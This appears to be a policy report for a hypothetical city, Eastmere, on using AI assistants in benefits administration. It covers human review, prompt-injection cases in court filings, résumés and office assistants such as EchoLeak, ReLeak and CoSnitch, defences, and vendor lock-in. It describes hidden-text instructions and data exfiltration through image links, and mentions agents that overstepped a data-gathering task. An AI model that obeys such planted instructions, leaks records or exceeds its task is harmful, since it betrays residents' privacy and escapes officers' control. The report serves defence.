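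Good suggestions helped a great deal. With a chatbot that was at least 96 per cent accurate, caseworkers got about 76 per cent of questions right. On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers were right 38 per cent of the time, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own. Accuracy on these fell by about two-thirds, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because the comparison included only four easy questions.

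The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it really was was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not depend noticeably on its quality. They also rejected many correct suggestions, so they were not following it blindly. On hard questions, even caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got only 65 per cent right.

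An officer in Eastmere could open the application and read it, an important advantage over the caseworkers, whom Gosciak and colleagues asked not to look anything up. The experiment therefore applies mostly to officers who are too busy to check. It also tested knowledge of the rules, whereas a manipulated summary misstates the facts of a case. Even an officer who knows the income limit by heart has to check the form to learn an applicant's income.

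Other research shows less deference. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition and did not trust the system blindly. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Cisneros-González and colleagues also caution that public-sector experiments do not support assuming that officials always defer.

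The police results suggest that an officer would probably question a summary that sent an obvious emergency to the archive. She seems less likely to notice a false income that makes an application look routine, because nothing would seem wrong to her. This is an inference, since none of these experiments gave officials a tampered file.

A city also cannot rely on its officers' opinion of the assistant. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. The AI drafted questions for the officials to put to workers and employers. The officials rated it highly, but their work was no better or faster than that of colleagues who worked without it.

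Human review therefore helps, but it is unreliable. It works best when the officer checks a specific fact against its original source, and worst when she reads a fluent summary and judges whether it seems right. Checking everything would use up most of the time the assistant saves. A city could instead require officers to check the few facts that decide a case, such as income and bank details, and to read a random sample of files in full.

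Reading the original also works better against some attacks than others. An officer who opens the landlord's letter will probably question a visible instruction to the assistant, but she will not see one written in white text on a white background.

### Hidden text in court filings

Hidden instructions have begun to appear in documents outside the laboratory, and the best-documented attempts targeted courts. On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an account by a lawyer who studies AI. The instruction was for any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

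The attempt failed because the court does not use AI to review or decide filings. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while working on paper and looked more closely. He denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It* reports that he did use AI tools to prepare his decision on the hidden text, and checked their output himself.

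The court warned the plaintiff on 31 July and called a hearing for 4 August. He kept hiding messages in his filings, but these were jokes, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video. He said the original instructions were an audit of whether the court was using AI. The judge still sanctioned him on 6 August and compared the hidden text to a secret communication that the other side could neither see nor answer. The plaintiff may continue his case but must now file everything on paper.

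The text probably wouldn't have worked even if the court had used AI. Reporters at the technology news site 404 Media tested the motion for their article *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* by uploading it to ChatGPT and asking it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the reporters asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. One test with one model is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the low success rate for hidden text in the municipal experiment.

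A Brazilian case from earlier in 2026 is closer to what a city might face, because the court did use AI tools. Two lawyers put white text in a petition telling the court's AI to review the document without challenging it, regardless of the AI's other instructions. *AI Prompt Injections*, advice to employers from the law firm Mintz, reports that the court found the text and fined them. The attempts in both countries became public because somebody caught them. Successful attempts would be much less likely to become known, so we can't tell from these cases how often the method works.

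### Hidden text in nearly 200,000 résumés

The only large count of hidden instructions comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the hiring platform hireEZ, the oldest from 2019. The detector first searched for text that was too small or too close to the background colour for a person to see. A language model then classified that text as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 per cent.

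Most of the flagged résumés contained no instructions. In the collection's two sets, 90.5 and 95.7 per cent of them hid only professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The researchers call this data injection and count it as a form of prompt injection. But applicants were already doing it in 2019, before language models were common in hiring, probably to get past software that searched for keywords. Commands, such as an order to ignore previous instructions and recommend the applicant, appeared in roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400.

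The researchers describe 1 per cent as a lower bound because their detector may have missed some cases, but their own checks make this less certain. They estimated that about 14 per cent of the detector's alarms were false, which would bring the share down to about 0.9 per cent. They also inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had passed as clean and found no hidden text, but that sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of 1 or 2 per cent, which would double or triple the total.

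The trend is also somewhat unclear, although Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes it as accelerating quickly. In the set that goes back to 2019, the share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. The share also fell in the newer set, but the estimated number of such résumés kept growing because more people were applying for jobs.

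Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text got anybody an interview. A city also cannot assume that 1 per cent of aid applicants would do the same. Many job seekers expect software to screen them and have seen advice on how to beat it, while a tenant behind on her rent may not know that the city uses AI. The study shows that people with no technical training will hide text in official-looking documents when they think a machine is reading. It also shows that they mostly hide facts instead of instructions, and the filter in the municipal experiment failed to stop false facts.

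### Checking uploads before the assistant reads them

Existing prompt-injection detectors did badly on the résumés because they look for commands. Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One caught five of the 100, another caught seven, and the third caught 87 but also flagged nearly all the résumés without hidden text.

Comparing what a person can see with what software extracts is more promising, since it works whether the hidden text is an order or a list of skills. The main résumé detector took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent per file, so Eastmere could scan 10,000 applications for about a dollar. A slower method, in which a model compares images of the pages with the extracted text, would cost about $134 for the same number and raise fewer false alarms. The city could also convert every upload to an image and let the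 assistant read only the image, which would discard most text that people can't see. Very pale text might survive, though. The Connecticut plaintiff told 404 Media that a scan of a paper filing could still contain light-grey writing.

None of these checks would catch instructions in visible text, which were the more successful kind in the municipal experiment. To catch them, the city would still need the filter, the comparison with the official form and an officer who opens the original.

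A person should also review a flagged file before the city takes any action. The false alarms in the résumé study included decorative text and watermark fragments left by conversion software, and an applicant who used a free template could submit either without knowing it. An aid application can also include documents the applicant did not write. If the hidden line is in the landlord's letter, the officer should ask for a clean copy and continue with the tenant's case.

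## Assistants that can read private records or take actions

The assistant in the municipal experiment could only write a proposal, so its mistakes did no harm until an officer acted on them. An assistant that can search other people's files, send email or start payments may do harm before anyone checks its work.

### The three conditions for data theft

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if the assistant has access to private data, reads content that an outsider can write, and has some way to send information out (Willison, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

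Suppose Eastmere's housing officers get an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the case files and sends replies. A landlord who wants to know where a former tenant now lives emails a routine question and adds an instruction to look up her new address and include it in the reply. The assistant could then send him information from case files that he has no access to. The table shows what changes if the city removes one condition at a time.

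| What the city takes away | Attacks that end | Attacks that remain | Work the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private records, including other emails | Theft of addresses, payslips and medical letters | False or abusive replies from the city's address | Answering questions about a resident's case |
| Email and files from outsiders | Nearly all injection by outsiders | Instructions that an insider plants | Handling residents' email |
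| Every way to send information out | Delivery of stolen data to an outsider | False summaries and misrouted cases | Replying without an officer |

Other kinds of harm require only two conditions: the agent can change records or start payments, and an outsider can get the agent to read an instruction. For example, a landlord who wants a tenant's rent money sent to a different account does not need to learn anything private.

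Security researchers at Meta have turned the three conditions into an "Agents Rule of Two", according to AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*. Under this rule, an agent should normally meet no more than two of them. But useful assistants often need all three, as a book chapter from the technical publisher Manning points out. Eastmere's does, because its job is to answer outsiders' questions about private cases.

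### Weaknesses in office assistants

Researchers have repeatedly found all three conditions in products that cities use. Most City of Calgary employees, for example, have Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Western Standard's *City of Calgary blocks ChatGPT on networks over privacy and security concerns*. Copilot can search the emails and files that its user is allowed to open.

The company Aim Security found the best-known weakness in Copilot, EchoLeak, in January 2025. An outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary office correspondence so that Microsoft's filter did not recognise them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's software then sent the information to the outsider when it tried to load the image.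 The employee did not have to click on anything.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the flaw of that name the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in regular use. But data was extracted only in the researchers' own tests, and Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the method against customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published the details. Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Willison lists 14 products in which people found similar flaws between April 2023 and February 2025.

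GeminiJack was a similar weakness in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which searches an organisation's email, calendars and documents. An outsider could plant instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, and an employee's routine search would trigger them. Noma Labs discovered the flaw and demonstrated the data theft in a video. It told Google in June 2025, and the two had resolved the problem by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Google did not publish technical details of the fix, but Help Net Security reports that Google separated the search product from Gemini Enterprise.

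The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), a page in a public tracker of AI incidents, has contradictory entries on whether GeminiJack hurt anyone. One reports no actual harm, and another describes direct harm from leaked information. The first is more credible because the demonstration is the only theft that the published accounts describe.

Researchers found more weaknesses in Copilot in 2026. The security company Varonis discovered SearchLeak, which could expose emails, calendar entries, files and one-time codes for logging in to other services after one click on a genuine Microsoft link, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. On 3 December the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more weaknesses under the name ReLeak. The team had used AI agents to write and test the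 malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

| Weakness in Copilot | How the data could leave | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft Teams requested an image | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Bing, Microsoft's search engine, requested an image | By mid-2026 |
| ReLeak, code | A program that Copilot ran got around its network restrictions | 17 September 2026 |
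| ReLeak, documents | Microsoft's background software opened a link in a file that Copilot had created | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Bing requested an image | 15 November 2026 |

In four of the five cases, the request came from a Microsoft service, which let it get past restrictions on outside addresses. Microsoft closed each route, but the researchers kept finding others. Nobody has reported a customer losing data through any of them. The hackers in the headline of TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* were Cato's researchers.

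Data can also reach an attacker indirectly, rather than going straight to the attacker's server. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Miggo showed that Gemini could put summaries of private meetings into a new calendar event, which an outsider could see in some organisations. Google has since mitigated the problem, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Check Point, another security company, got ChatGPT to pass a user's Gmail data to a stranger's account through internal storage that both accounts could reach. OpenAI closed that route, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

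Attackers can also use an assistant to steal a user's login details. In December 2025 researchers hid text in a document that made Vincent, a legal research assistant, display a false login screen. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker. The platform that runs Vincent has government customers, and its owner fixed the flaw, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. A city attorney could have encountered this attack in a document from the opposing side in a lawsuit.

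Tools for programmers have a worse record than office assistants. AgentWiki reports that an attacker put instructions into the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding tool. An AI agent that sorted the reports followed them, and the attacker obtained the credentials for publishing new versions of the software. A malicious version was then released. A wiki is weak evidence, though its entry cites a March 2026 article by Willison. Cline's sorting agent resembles one that sorts 311 requests, because both read whatever the public submits. A city should therefore keep its sorting agent from reaching passwords or unrelated records.

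### The warning to state and local governments

The most direct assessment of the risk to American cities is the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), which is a forecast rather than a count of attacks. CIS, which runs a centre for sharing threat information among state and local governments, judged that prompt injection is "likely an increasing threat" to them because they have widely adopted generative AI, the technology is susceptible, and attackers intend to target it.

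The evidence behind it is mostly indirect. The adoption survey that Help Net Security quotes covered 51 chief information officers of states and territories, not cities, and 82 per cent of them said that employees used generative AI in their daily work. The Center for Internet Security's press release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), describes real-world examples in which attackers stole data, but Help Net Security calls several of the same examples proofs of concept. GeminiJack is one of these, and it was a proof of concept.

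At least one case occurred outside a laboratory. In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, contained a prompt for the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon released a patch two days later. A filter on incoming email would not have helped because the prompt was part of the product.

CIS recommends that governments set rules for employees' use of generative AI and train staff to recognise its risks. It also advises them to keep an inventory of the data and systems that each tool can reach, and to limit that access to what the tool needs. A human should approve high-impact actions, such as running code or deleting data. CIS also recommends including AI in penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. CIS offers such tests itself, but the advice is sensible whoever carries them out.

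No public report appears to describe an outsider using prompt injection to steal a city's records or to make a city's agent act. The nearest attempts in the public sector, instructions hidden in court filings in Connecticut and Brazil, failed. The victim of a theft like EchoLeak would see few signs of it, so the lack of reports is not strong evidence that no such attack has happened. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* describes a different problem from 2026, in which agents apparently overstepped a data-gathering task without any outsider's instructions.

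### Limiting access and closing the exits

Filters and labels on outside text reduce the number of successful attacks, but an attacker can try again. Willison objects to products that promise to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. An assistant that can't open the case files can't leak them, however many malicious emails an attacker sends.

Under the principle of least access, an assistant can reach only what its current task requires. An officer in Eastmere may be allowed to open 10,000 case files, and an assistant with all her permissions could search every one. The city could let the assistant read only the case she has open. The landlord's instruction to find his former tenant would then fail unless the tenant's case was the open one, and a successful attack would expose one file instead of 10,000. But the assistant could no longer tell the officer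 whether the same landlord had sent suspicious letters in other cases.

Cities may have to correct their permissions before introducing an assistant. Old sharing settings and public links often let employees open more than anyone intended, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. This mattered less when employees had to look for files themselves, but an assistant can search thousands in moments. Permissions can also fail. Microsoft has fixed a fault that let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential despite rules against it.

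Michael Bargury, a founder of the AI security company Zenity, doubts that restricting files is enough. He compares it to "a game of Whac-a-Mole" and recommends assuming that agents will find sensitive data, then detecting and reacting quickly. The Copilot weaknesses partly support him, since fixing one way for data to leak left others open. But his company sells AI security, and detecting a leak of a tenant's address does not undo it. Eastmere should restrict the files first and use monitoring to catch what the restrictions miss.

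Willison found that suppliers had promptly fixed almost all of the weaknesses on his list, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. He warns that they cannot do this for customers who combine tools from different sources. Eastmere's contractor has done that, so the city would have to ask the contractor to list every such route. The list should include images and links in the assistant's answers, shared calendars and any program the assistant can run.

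Restricting replies to addresses on the case record would stop the assistant from writing to a stranger, but it could still write to the landlord, whose address is on the record because he is a party to the case. A standard reply with blanks only for the case number and the list of missing documents is safer, because it has no space for anyone's home address. Ordinary software could fill in the blanks, and staff would have to answer unusual questions themselves.

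### Separating reading from acting

A city can also divide the work between two programs. In Eastmere, a model with no access to case files or email tools could read each message and fill in a short form, choosing the type of request from a list of eight and copying the case number. A second program would receive only the form, not the landlord's message, and could then look up the case and send a standard reply.

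The separation limits what an attack can achieve but does not prevent every error. A hidden instruction could still make the reader choose the wrong request type, and misrouting was the most successful attack in the undefended municipal assistant. The second program should therefore check that the sender belongs to the case before it replies. The form must also stay narrow. If it included a free-text summary for a second language model to read, the reader could copy the landlord's instruction into the summary and so pass it to the second model.

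Reddy and Gujral suggest enclosing outside text in tags, as in the municipal experiment. This costs less than running two programs, but one model still reads everything and holds all the permissions. They also write that Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak reportedly included an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. That is a firmer boundary, though Copilot may then miss information its user needs.

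No city appears to have published a measure of how much less useful such limits made its assistant. Eastmere could find out by running the narrow form on a month of old emails and counting those that fitted none of its eight types. Officers would have to handle such emails themselves, so the city could use the count to decide whether to add a type or accept the extra work.

### Human approval and logs

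In Eastmere, the actions that need a person's approval include payments, changes of bank details, deletions and messages that contain personal information.

The usual objection is that approval becomes routine. An officer who has approved hundreds of harmless messages will probably start approving them without reading them. The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers partly supports this worry, because the chatbot's accuracy hardly affected how often they agreed with it. However, the caseworkers were answering questions about rules, not approving payments.

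The best approach is for the assistant to ask for approval less often and make each request easier to check. Suppose it prepares 300 replies a day and an officer spends 20 seconds approving each one. That takes 100 minutes, but 20 seconds is not enough to compare a reply with the case file. If 280 of the replies are standard ones that ordinary software can check, the officer has to approve only 20 and can spend three minutes on each, which takes an hour.

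The approval screen should show facts from their original source instead of the assistant's explanation, because an attacker may have influenced that explanation. The EchoLeak email, for instance, told Copilot not to mention the email. For a payment, the screen could show the account number on file beside the new one and require a phone call to the tenant if they differ. Eastmere could also mix harmless false requests with the real ones and count how many the officers reject, to check whether they are approving requests out of habit.

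Approval also covers only what the software treats as an action. In the ReLeak tests, Copilot did not request the user's approval before information went out. An officer who had to approve every email would still not have seen an image request that carried data out, so approval cannot replace blocking the routes by which data can leave.

Logs can show which tenants the city must warn and which records it must restore after a theft, though they cannot stop one that takes seconds. A useful log lists the files the assistant opened, the outside text it had read and everything it sent. A city using an assistant that runs on a supplier's servers needs the supplier's logs as well, because the city's own network records may not show the theft. An attack using ShadowLeak, a weakness in a ChatGPT research agent with access to Gmail, succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The stolen data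 left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own monitoring might not have detected it.

After an attack, staff should also inspect anything the assistant has stored for later conversations. Varonis found that attackers could use CoSnitch, a weakness mainly in the personal version of Copilot, to plant instructions in the assistant's memory. Changing the password did not remove them, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall'assistente stesso*. Microsoft fixed the weakness in August 2026, and Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

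## Vendor lock-in and the cost of changing supplier

The narrow forms, standard replies and logs that protect Eastmere's assistant run on the contractor's software, so a new supplier would have to rebuild them. That work is part of the switching cost, the one-off expense, time and disruption of moving to another supplier. A city is locked in when the switching cost keeps it with its supplier despite a better offer.

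### Lock-in and other reasons to stay

In their economics survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say a product has switching costs if buyers will purchase it repeatedly and find it costly to switch sellers. The same problem arises with follow-on purchases such as service and repair. The first purchase in effect commits the buyer to a series of purchases, but the contract often fixes only the early prices. Companies therefore compete hard for the first contract and less hard for later ones. Lock-in is seldom absolute, and some cities have cancelled contracts for licence plate cameras despite the trouble of replacing them.

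A long relationship with one supplier does not prove lock-in. The city may be satisfied and choose to stay even if moving were free. It may also face a monopoly, where free switching would not help because no other company sells a suitable product.

Favouritism in bidding can also keep out a better offer, but it happens before the city signs a contract. In 2025, an employee in Bellingham, Washington, was leading the replacement of the city's old utility billing software. After demonstrations by five suppliers, staff strongly preferred VertexOne, but the purchasing manager said the city had to hold a competition. The employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour VertexOne over a rival, Origin SmartCity, and for one that would exclude the rival without saying so. Two of the chatbot's suggestions appeared word for word in the final documents, according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer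 asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract*.

VertexOne won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million. Origin SmartCity came second among 13 applicants with a bid $1 million lower. The records show no financial motive. The tender's wording may not have decided the result, since staff already preferred VertexOne. The city opened an independent investigation.

Bellingham was replacing its old software and would have paid to switch whichever company won, so switching costs do not explain the preference. They will matter later, because a company's system is expensive to replace once it handles more than 400,000 payments a year. A biased competition can therefore decide who supplies a city for much longer than five years.

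### When switching pays

A city saves money by switching only if its yearly savings, discounted to their value today, add up to more than the switching cost. Savings are discounted because money is worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a dollar saved a year from now is worth 1/1.04 dollars today, or about 96 cents.

Suppose Eastmere pays its supplier $500,000 a year and a rival offers an equally good system for $400,000. The city expects to use the new system for five years, and moving to it would cost $600,000. The savings are worth

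$100,000 × (1/1.04 + 1/1.04² + 1/1.04³ + 1/1.04⁴ + 1/1.04⁵) ≈ $445,000.

The saving from switching is less than the $600,000 cost of moving, so the city stays with its current supplier, although it pays a quarter more than the rival would charge. It would need to use the new system for seven years to recover the cost of moving.

The supplier could charge even more. The sum in brackets is about 4.45, so a yearly saving of $135,000 would be worth roughly $600,000. Eastmere would therefore gain nothing by leaving until its current supplier's price passed about $535,000. In practice the supplier can only guess at the city's switching cost, and if it guesses too high it loses the customer.

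Lock-in can still be harmless if the customer gets an early discount as large as the later overcharge. The companies that competed for Eastmere's first contract would have known that the winner could later charge extra, and each could have offered a discount to win the contract. In the simplest economic models, these discounts equal everything the customer later overpays. Farrell and Klemperer consider those models misleading, because companies may spend the money on wasteful marketing instead of discounts, and because prices that start low and end high distort customers' decisions about how much to buy and when to change supplier. On balance, they think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

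City politics may make this worse. A mayor who signs a cheap first contract saves money in this year's budget, while a successor may have to pay the higher price later.

### What Eastmere would have to pay for

The amounts in the table are invented, but the types of cost are those that a city with a similar system would face.

| Part of the cost | What the city would have to do | Amount |
|---|---|---|
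| Data formats | Export and convert the case files and knowledge base, and pay the old supplier a $20,000 export fee | $90,000 |
| Prompts and tests | Adjust the prompts to a new model, retrain the urgency labels and test both | $110,000 |
| Links to other systems | Reconnect email, case records and the finance system | $160,000 |
| Staff habits | Train officers and accept slower work for some weeks | $80,000 |
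| Contract terms | Pay a penalty for leaving early, and pay both suppliers during the changeover | $100,000 |
| Records duties | Keep past decisions and the logs behind them readable for as long as the law requires | $60,000 |
| Total | | $600,000 |

Most of these costs also arise when a city replaces an ordinary database, but the work on prompts and tests is largely new. Two models can respond differently to the same prompt, so staff have to recheck everything they adjusted to suit the old one. Maricopa County, for example, would probably want to rerun many of its 11,000 test prompts on a different model.

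AI adds to a city's existing duties to keep records. If a tenant appeals against a decision from two years ago, the city may need the summary that the officer read and the documents it was based on, even though the city no longer has the assistant that wrote the summary.

Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer, argues in a commentary on federal agencies that a customer can own its data and still be unable to use it elsewhere. His examples are models that a supplier has fine-tuned for the customer, the vectors behind the customer's search system and agents built with one company's tools. With most closed commercial models, these can't be moved to a new supplier, but a city can often rebuild them. The new supplier can compute new vectors from the original documents, and it can fine-tune another model if the city has kept the training examples. Rebuilding would be much harder for a city that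 let its contractor keep the only copy of this material.

Garland also predicts that employees will become attached to AI tools in a way that resembles a personal relationship. He offers no measurements, but the Colorado unemployment officials rated an unhelpful AI tool highly, which gives the idea some support.

Current AI models can also make changing supplier cheaper, because they can rewrite the code that connects systems and convert files between formats. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree".

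If coding agents halved Eastmere's costs for data formats and links, its total switching cost would fall from $600,000 to $475,000, still more than the $445,000 in savings. The city would stay, but the highest price its supplier could charge would drop from about $535,000 to $507,000. If agents also halved the work on prompts and tests, the total would be $420,000, and Eastmere would gain about $25,000 by leaving.

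The last of these reductions is the least certain because, although a model can run thousands of tests overnight, somebody who knows the housing rules still has to decide which answers are right. Coding agents also do not remove any penalty for leaving a contract early or the duty to keep records.

### Nearly free AI for US federal agencies

The most striking introductory offers in AI so far went to the US federal government, not to cities. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, arranged deals that gave the whole executive branch access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and to Google's Gemini for 47 cents. According to Garland, 3.4 million users had access through these deals by May 2026, somewhat more than the estimated size of the federal workforce.

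Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, filed formal protests and called the offers "100% designed to get people locked in". The Government Accountability Office dismissed the protests in December on jurisdictional grounds, so it did not rule on the lock-in argument.

The offers fit the economic theory, since companies that expect profitable renewals have a reason to give the first year away. But they would also make sense as ordinary advertising, and so far they are not evidence of a later price rise. Garland cites the Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays Microsoft $930 million a year, as an example of what a $1 deal might become after 30 years. That contract covers software the department has relied on for decades, so it is a weak guide to the future price of a chatbot.

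The offers generally covered only the suppliers' own chat windows, not the programming interfaces that let an agency's software send requests to a model. Agencies therefore could not use the deals to build a system that switches between suppliers, but they also had less opportunity to build anything that would be expensive to move. An agency with three nearly free chatbots can also compare them, and the main obstacle to switching is probably its employees' habits.

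A city with a similar offer should compare prices over the whole period. Suppose one supplier gives Eastmere the first year free and then charges $535,000 for each of the next four, while another charges $400,000 in all five. At the same discount rate, the first offer costs about $1.87 million and the second $1.78 million, so the offer with the free year is about $87,000 more expensive.

### Munich's move to Linux and back

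Munich tried to leave a dominant supplier, Microsoft, long before cities used generative AI. In 2003 the city had to replace Windows NT 4.0 on its office computers because Microsoft was about to end support for it. The city would have had to pay for a move anyway, so leaving Microsoft then was relatively cheap. The council chose free software based on the Linux operating system, mainly to gain independence from suppliers.

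The project, LiMux, was slow. The city paused it in 2004 to investigate software patents and began the migration in late 2006. It also had to develop its own program, WollMux, to manage letterheads, forms and standard text. By October 2013 it had moved more than 15,000 of about 18,000 desktop computers, and it reported saving €11.7 million.

In 2014 the mayor, Dieter Reiter, and his deputy considered returning to Windows because of alleged productivity problems. A city spokesman attributed most of the complaints to compatibility problems in the office software, which another free product could fix. The head of the city's IT services said complaints were no more common than usual for an organisation of that size. In November 2017 the council nevertheless voted to return to Windows by 2020. Supporters cited unhappy users and a lack of software for Linux. The consultancy Accenture, which the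 city had hired to review its IT, found that the most important problems were organisational.

Some critics linked the decision to Microsoft's move of its German headquarters to Munich in 2016, but Reiter denied that he had started the reversal out of gratitude. A new coalition changed direction again in 2020 and decided to prefer open standards and free software wherever technically and financially possible. The city set up an office for open-source software in 2024.

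Munich moved most of its computers, so the case is weak evidence that a city cannot leave a supplier. It does suggest that the switching cost is hard to predict and that a city may have to pay it twice. The city itself reported the savings in 2012, so the figure cannot include the cost of going back. The case also shows that a switch depends heavily on work outside the software itself, since officials must be able to open spreadsheets from other governments whatever software their own city has chosen.

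Open-source software does not remove lock-in either. Anyone may legally take over the code, but a new supplier still has to understand it. In *Soft-lockins in Public Sector Acquisitions of Open Source Software-solutions*, Persson and Linåker identified several causes of lock-in among municipalities that had bought open-source software. Some were technical, such as inadequate documentation and too few tests. Others came from the customers, including restrictive purchasing requirements and comfort with the status quo.

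### Evidence from Sweden and the UK

Swedish researchers have examined how public bodies prepare to leave Microsoft's online office software. In one study, they requested documents from 46 organisations, 25 of them local authorities. None had an effective plan for using its files independently after leaving the product, and none had all the licences the contract terms required. A later study found that no organisation had identified all the relevant contract terms before it started using the software. *Avoiding lock-in effects through obtaining all necessary licences* (Lundell, Gamalielsson and colleagues, 2023) examines a single large public body in more depth and also reports licensing problems.

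The missing exit plans matter more than the missing licences, some of which concern patents on a video format and would rarely affect a housing office. But the lack of a plan shows only that these bodies had not prepared to leave their suppliers, not what leaving would have cost or whether any of them wanted to.

Stockholm read the terms for Microsoft's software and declined it. A December 2021 report for the city's municipal board advised against the software for three main reasons, including that Microsoft could change the agreement at any time.

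Estimates of how many Swedish agencies consider themselves locked in vary with how non-responses are treated. A government inquiry received answers from 158 agencies and reported that 21 per cent saw lock-in as an obstacle to cost-effective IT. The researchers objected that only 52 agencies had answered that part of the questionnaire, and that more than 80 per cent of those described lock-in. If none of the agencies that skipped the question had a problem, the share would be a little over a quarter. If those agencies were like the ones that answered, it would be above 80 per cent. Agencies with a complaint were probably more likely to answer, so the true share is likely well below 80 per cent.

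The best figures on actual switching come from the UK, where fewer than 1 per cent of customers change cloud provider each year, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure. The obstacles to switching included egress fees (charges for moving data out of a provider's systems), incompatible features, and staff skills that did not transfer to another provider.

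Lock-in is a better explanation for the low switching rate than customer satisfaction alone. Many customers told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation on offer, but many also thought that the costs of switching or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits. Microsoft and Amazon had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which competition would normally reduce. These findings cover all cloud customers, from shops to ministries, so the rate for cities could be different.

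The CMA also cleared two practices that critics often blame for lock-in. It found that discounts for customers who commit to a certain amount of spending did not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could profitably match them. It found that free cloud credits did not harm competition either, but warned that they could if they grew.

In March 2026 the CMA announced that Microsoft and Amazon would drop egress fees for British customers who switch and lower them for those who use several clouds. The CMA did not consider this sufficient. It had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licensing terms, which make some Microsoft software more expensive on competitors' clouds than on Microsoft's own, and it decided to open an investigation into the company's business software in May. The investigation is directly relevant to city AI because Copilot works inside that software.

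### The EU's rules on switching

The EU has gone further than the UK and written a right to switch into law. Its Data Act, whose main rules took effect on 12 September 2025, applies to cloud computing and similar services. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* reproduces the articles on switching, which set out these steps:

1. The customer tells the provider that it wants to leave. The contract may not require more than two months' notice.
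2. The provider keeps the service running and helps with the move, normally for up to 30 days. If this is technically impossible, it has to explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer may also extend the period once.
3. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, after which the provider has to erase it.

Providers may charge for the switch until 12 January 2027, but only what it costs them, and must provide it free from that date. Customers on free plans have the same rights, so a free introductory offer to a European city would be covered.

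The ban applies to a small part of the total cost. A city in the EU with Eastmere's costs would save the $20,000 export fee and still pay $580,000. It would have to pay its engineers, and possibly both suppliers during the move, as Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January* points out. Penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early remain legal if they are proportionate. TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* reports that the French cloud company OVHcloud names proprietary formats, provider-specific services and staff trained on one system as obstacles that the law leaves in place. OVHcloud wants to win customers from larger competitors, but Eastmere's table supports its point.

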